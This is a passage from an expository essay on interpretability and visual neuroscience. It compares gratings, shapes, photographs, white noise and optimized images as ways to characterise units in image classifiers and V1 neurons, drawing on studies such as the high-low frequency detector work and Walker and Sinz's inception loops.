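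The unit's total before rectification shows which two orientations to combine, because vertical and horizontal gratings each raise it from −1.5 to −0.5. But if a unit in the next layer receives only this unit's output, no single grating changes the second unit's total, so a sweep of single gratings doesn't reveal which orientations to combine. Testing pairs is feasible in a network, but the number of combinations grows quickly as more gratings are combined. Jang and Tong's 1,500 gratings form about 1.1 million pairs and 560 million sets of three.

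The high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 are a real example. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), from Olah's group, describes 15 units in layer mixed3a that respond to fine detail on one side of the receptive field and coarse detail on the other. Their main inputs are two groups of units in the layer before, one for fine textures and one for coarse textures. The weights are nearly mirror images. Where the fine-texture units excite a detector, the coarse-texture units inhibit it, and the reverse holds on the other side. In simplified form, the total is

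$$(H_{\text{left}} - L_{\text{left}}) - (H_{\text{right}} - L_{\text{right}})$$

where $H$ and $L$ are the outputs of the fine-texture and coarse-texture units on each side. A grating that fills the image has the same frequency on both sides, so the two brackets cancel for every orientation and frequency.

Olah's group therefore designed new stimuli, with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. They varied the orientation of the whole picture and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered all 360°. Unlike gratings, these stimuli have to be rotated through the full circle, because half a turn swaps the fine and coarse sides. When the group tested the two sets of inputs with single-frequency patterns, the responses varied with frequency but little with orientation. So an ordinary frequency sweep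 describes the inputs well but not the units that combine them.

Photographs that activate these units often show a sharp object against a blurred background. The units also respond to texture changes that don't mark an object's edge, such as brushed metal next to a shiny screen, so they aren't simply boundary detectors, although many boundary detectors in the next layer take input from them. The group found similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, at about 30% of the depth of each network, so they aren't unique to InceptionV1.

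### Shapes as a richer family

The shapes that Pospisil's group showed AlexNet allow more varied responses than gratings do. The group drew 51 closed outlines at up to eight rotations each. Their model scores a point on the outline by its curvature $c$ and its angular position $\alpha$ around the centre of the shape:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(c-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2} - \frac{(\alpha-\mu_\alpha)^2}{2\sigma_\alpha^2}\right)$$

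Here $\mu_c$ and $\mu_\alpha$ are the preferred curvature and position, and $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_\alpha$ set the tuning widths. Curvature is positive at a bulge or point and negative at a dent. For instance, the model can describe a unit that responds to a sharp point at the upper left of an object.

The model's flexibility doesn't explain the fits. When each unit's responses were shuffled among the shapes, the correlation between the model and the responses was below 0.07 for 99% of units. In an untrained network, the correlation exceeded 0.5 for only 14% of units.

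A model can fit a unit's responses well and still give a misleading description of the unit. For one second-layer unit, a shape model's predictions correlated at 0.78 with the responses to the shapes, and the unit seemed to prefer a sharp point at the upper left. But the photographs that activated it most contained lines at one orientation, whether or not the lines were part of an object's outline. When the shapes were moved 13 pixels to the left, the unit's overall response stayed at 87% of its maximum, but its preferences among the shapes were almost unrelated to the original ones. A detector of points on objects should keep its preferences after such a shift. Orientation is probably a better description of this unit than shape.

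In the third to fifth layers, units' responses to photographs agreed with the shape model more often. One third-layer unit responded to the lower borders of light objects, especially dogs' paws. Its tuning to shapes therefore described part of its response to photographs, although colour and texture may matter too.

### Predicting responses to new images

The most demanding test is to build a model from the unit's measured tuning and use it to predict the unit's response to images that were not used in the measurement. The model is a Gabor filter followed by rectification for a simple-like unit, and a quadrature pair for a complex-like unit.

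In *Convolutional neural network models of V1 responses to complex patterns*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues ran a test of this kind on V1 neurons in two awake macaques. They showed one monkey 9,500 black-and-white patterns and the other about half as many. The patterns included bars and gratings, but most were curves, corners, crosses and combinations of these. For each neuron, they fitted several models to 80% of the patterns and tested them on the remaining 20%. The Gabor models contained one to three simple or complex components, and the main convolutional network had a single layer with nine filters.

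Zhang's group divided the neurons by a ratio similar to $D$, calling a neuron "higher-order" if its best response to the complex patterns was more than twice its best response to bars and gratings. The convolutional models outperformed the others for both kinds of neuron, but the gain was larger for higher-order ones. In the first monkey, their relative gain in explained variance over generalized linear models, which include linear and quadratic filters, was 34% for orientation-tuned neurons and 52% for higher-order ones. The Gabor models did about as well as the generalized linear models, or worse. Even for orientation-tuned neurons, the convolutional models' relative gain over the Gabor models rose from 27% with bars and gratings to 49% with all patterns.

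This is good evidence that a model can describe responses to gratings reasonably well and still fail on other images. The labels are less certain because there were almost five times as many complex patterns as bars and gratings, which gave the best complex pattern more chances to produce a large response. The result also doesn't apply directly to photographs. On those, Cadena's group found that a network trained on the recordings had a relative gain of only about 9% over a Gabor model, but their Gabor model combined many filters per neuron, while Zhang's used at most a few.

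Zhang and colleagues found that the networks' advantage came more from rectification and from repeating the same filter at neighbouring positions than from adding more kinds of filter. A second-layer unit in an image classifier also combines rectified filters at neighbouring positions, so a single Gabor function can fail to describe it even if each of its inputs is a perfect Gabor filter.

### The best stimulus for mouse V1 neurons

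In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), Walker, Sinz and colleagues showed 5,000 photographs to each of five awake mice, recorded from V1, and trained a model to predict the responses. For each of 150 neurons per mouse, they synthesized an image that maximized the neuron's predicted response. Over the following days, they showed these images to the same neurons, with mean brightness and contrast matched across images.

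Many of the optimized images didn't look like Gabor patches. They contained sharp corners, checkerboards and curved strokes. Different random starting images led to similar results. The group used the same network to search a fine grid of parameters for the best Gabor patch for comparison.

| Compared with | Neurons that responded more to the optimized image | Significantly more | Significantly less |
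|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | 569 of 750 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped to the same area | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

The result for Gabor patches is convincing because real neurons, not just the model, responded more to the optimized images. But it comes from one mouse, and from neurons chosen because they responded reliably and the models predicted their responses reasonably well. The counts also don't show how much stronger the responses were. V1 neurons in mice may differ from those in primates, and Walker and Sinz suggest that complex selectivity this early in visual processing may be especially useful to small animals.

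When the group used each optimized image as a linear filter, the filter predicted the neuron's responses less well than the ordinary linear receptive field did. An optimized image is therefore a good way to test whether a unit prefers Gabor patches, but a poor replacement for a tuning curve.

### The dispute over artificial and natural stimuli

Neuroscientists argued about these problems long before anyone used gratings to study image classifiers. In December 2005, *Nature Neuroscience* published two opposing articles. In *A natural approach to studying vision*, Felsen and Dan (2005) argued that natural stimuli are vital for understanding how neural circuits process what animals see, and that experiments with simple stimuli may not be enough.

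Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, replied that researchers should build models with artificial stimuli and test them with natural ones. They pointed out that physiologists had discovered the main additions to the standard model of V1 neurons, such as contrast gain control and surround suppression, with bars and gratings, not photographs. Their main objection to photographs is that the features in them are correlated. A neuron that responds to photographs of tree trunks, for example, might be responding to the vertical edges, the bark texture or the contrast with the background, which tend to occur together. Statistical methods can correct for such correlations, but only by assuming what kind of computation the neuron performs.

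Rust and Movshon also said that nobody had shown a V1 response to natural stimuli that the updated standard model couldn't explain. This is weaker support than it sounds because, as they acknowledged, nobody could yet fit the whole model to a single neuron. They accepted the use of natural stimuli to explore brain areas whose neurons were poorly understood.

The two sides agreed on how to judge success. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005), which Dan and Rust both co-wrote, says that researchers will know what the visual system does once they can predict its responses to arbitrary stimuli, including natural ones. The two sides still disagreed about method. In the Vision Sciences Society symposium *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology*, Movshon again argued that researchers don't have to study vision with pictures of the natural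 world just because it evolved there.

The network studies support parts of both positions. Photographs are better for discovering features such as high-low frequency detectors, but separating the effect of orientation from that of the frequency ratio would have been hard without artificial stimuli. Pospisil's group argues that artificial stimuli often reveal important properties of a unit even when they vary only a few of the features it responds to. Their second-layer example also shows why researchers need to check those properties against photographs.

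Researchers have less practical reason to choose between gratings and photographs when they study networks, because they can easily test a network with both. They can also edit a photograph to remove the bark texture while leaving the edges, and measure how the unit's response changes.

### White noise, optimized images and held-out photographs

White noise avoids the correlations in photographs because every pixel varies independently. If a unit is a linear filter followed by rectification, multiplying each noise image by the unit's response and averaging the results gives an image proportional to the filter. For an energy-model unit, this average is zero because an image and its negative produce the same response, so one has to analyse how pairs of pixels vary together in the images that produce large responses. Rust and Movshon stress that these methods fit a particular kind of model,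 so they don't reveal an arbitrary computation.

The bigger problem is that noise rarely contains what a deeper unit responds to. If a filter covers $n$ grey pixels, its response to an image that matches it exactly is $\sqrt{n}$ times the standard deviation of its responses to noise with the same pixel contrast. That is 11 standard deviations for an 11 × 11 filter and 51 for a 51 × 51 filter. A unit with a high threshold may therefore never respond to noise. Zhang's group found that a limited amount of white noise wasn't enough to recover the right parameters, even assuming that their convolutional model was correct. In a network, noise is most useful in the first few layers.

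Optimized images are easier to make for a network unit than for an animal's neuron, because the gradient can be computed from the unit itself rather than a model of it. Comparing the best Gabor patch with an optimized image of the same contrast gives a stricter version of the drive ratio, since the response to even the best photograph may be far below the unit's maximum. In the models of Walker and Sinz's neurons, only 1.6% of photographs produced more than half the response to the optimized image. Optimization can stop at a local peak, so it should be run from several different starting images.

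Held-out photographs test the whole description, not just its peak, as long as the experimenter settles the description before choosing the photographs at random. Looking at the photographs with the largest errors can also help the experimenter decide which stimuli to draw next.
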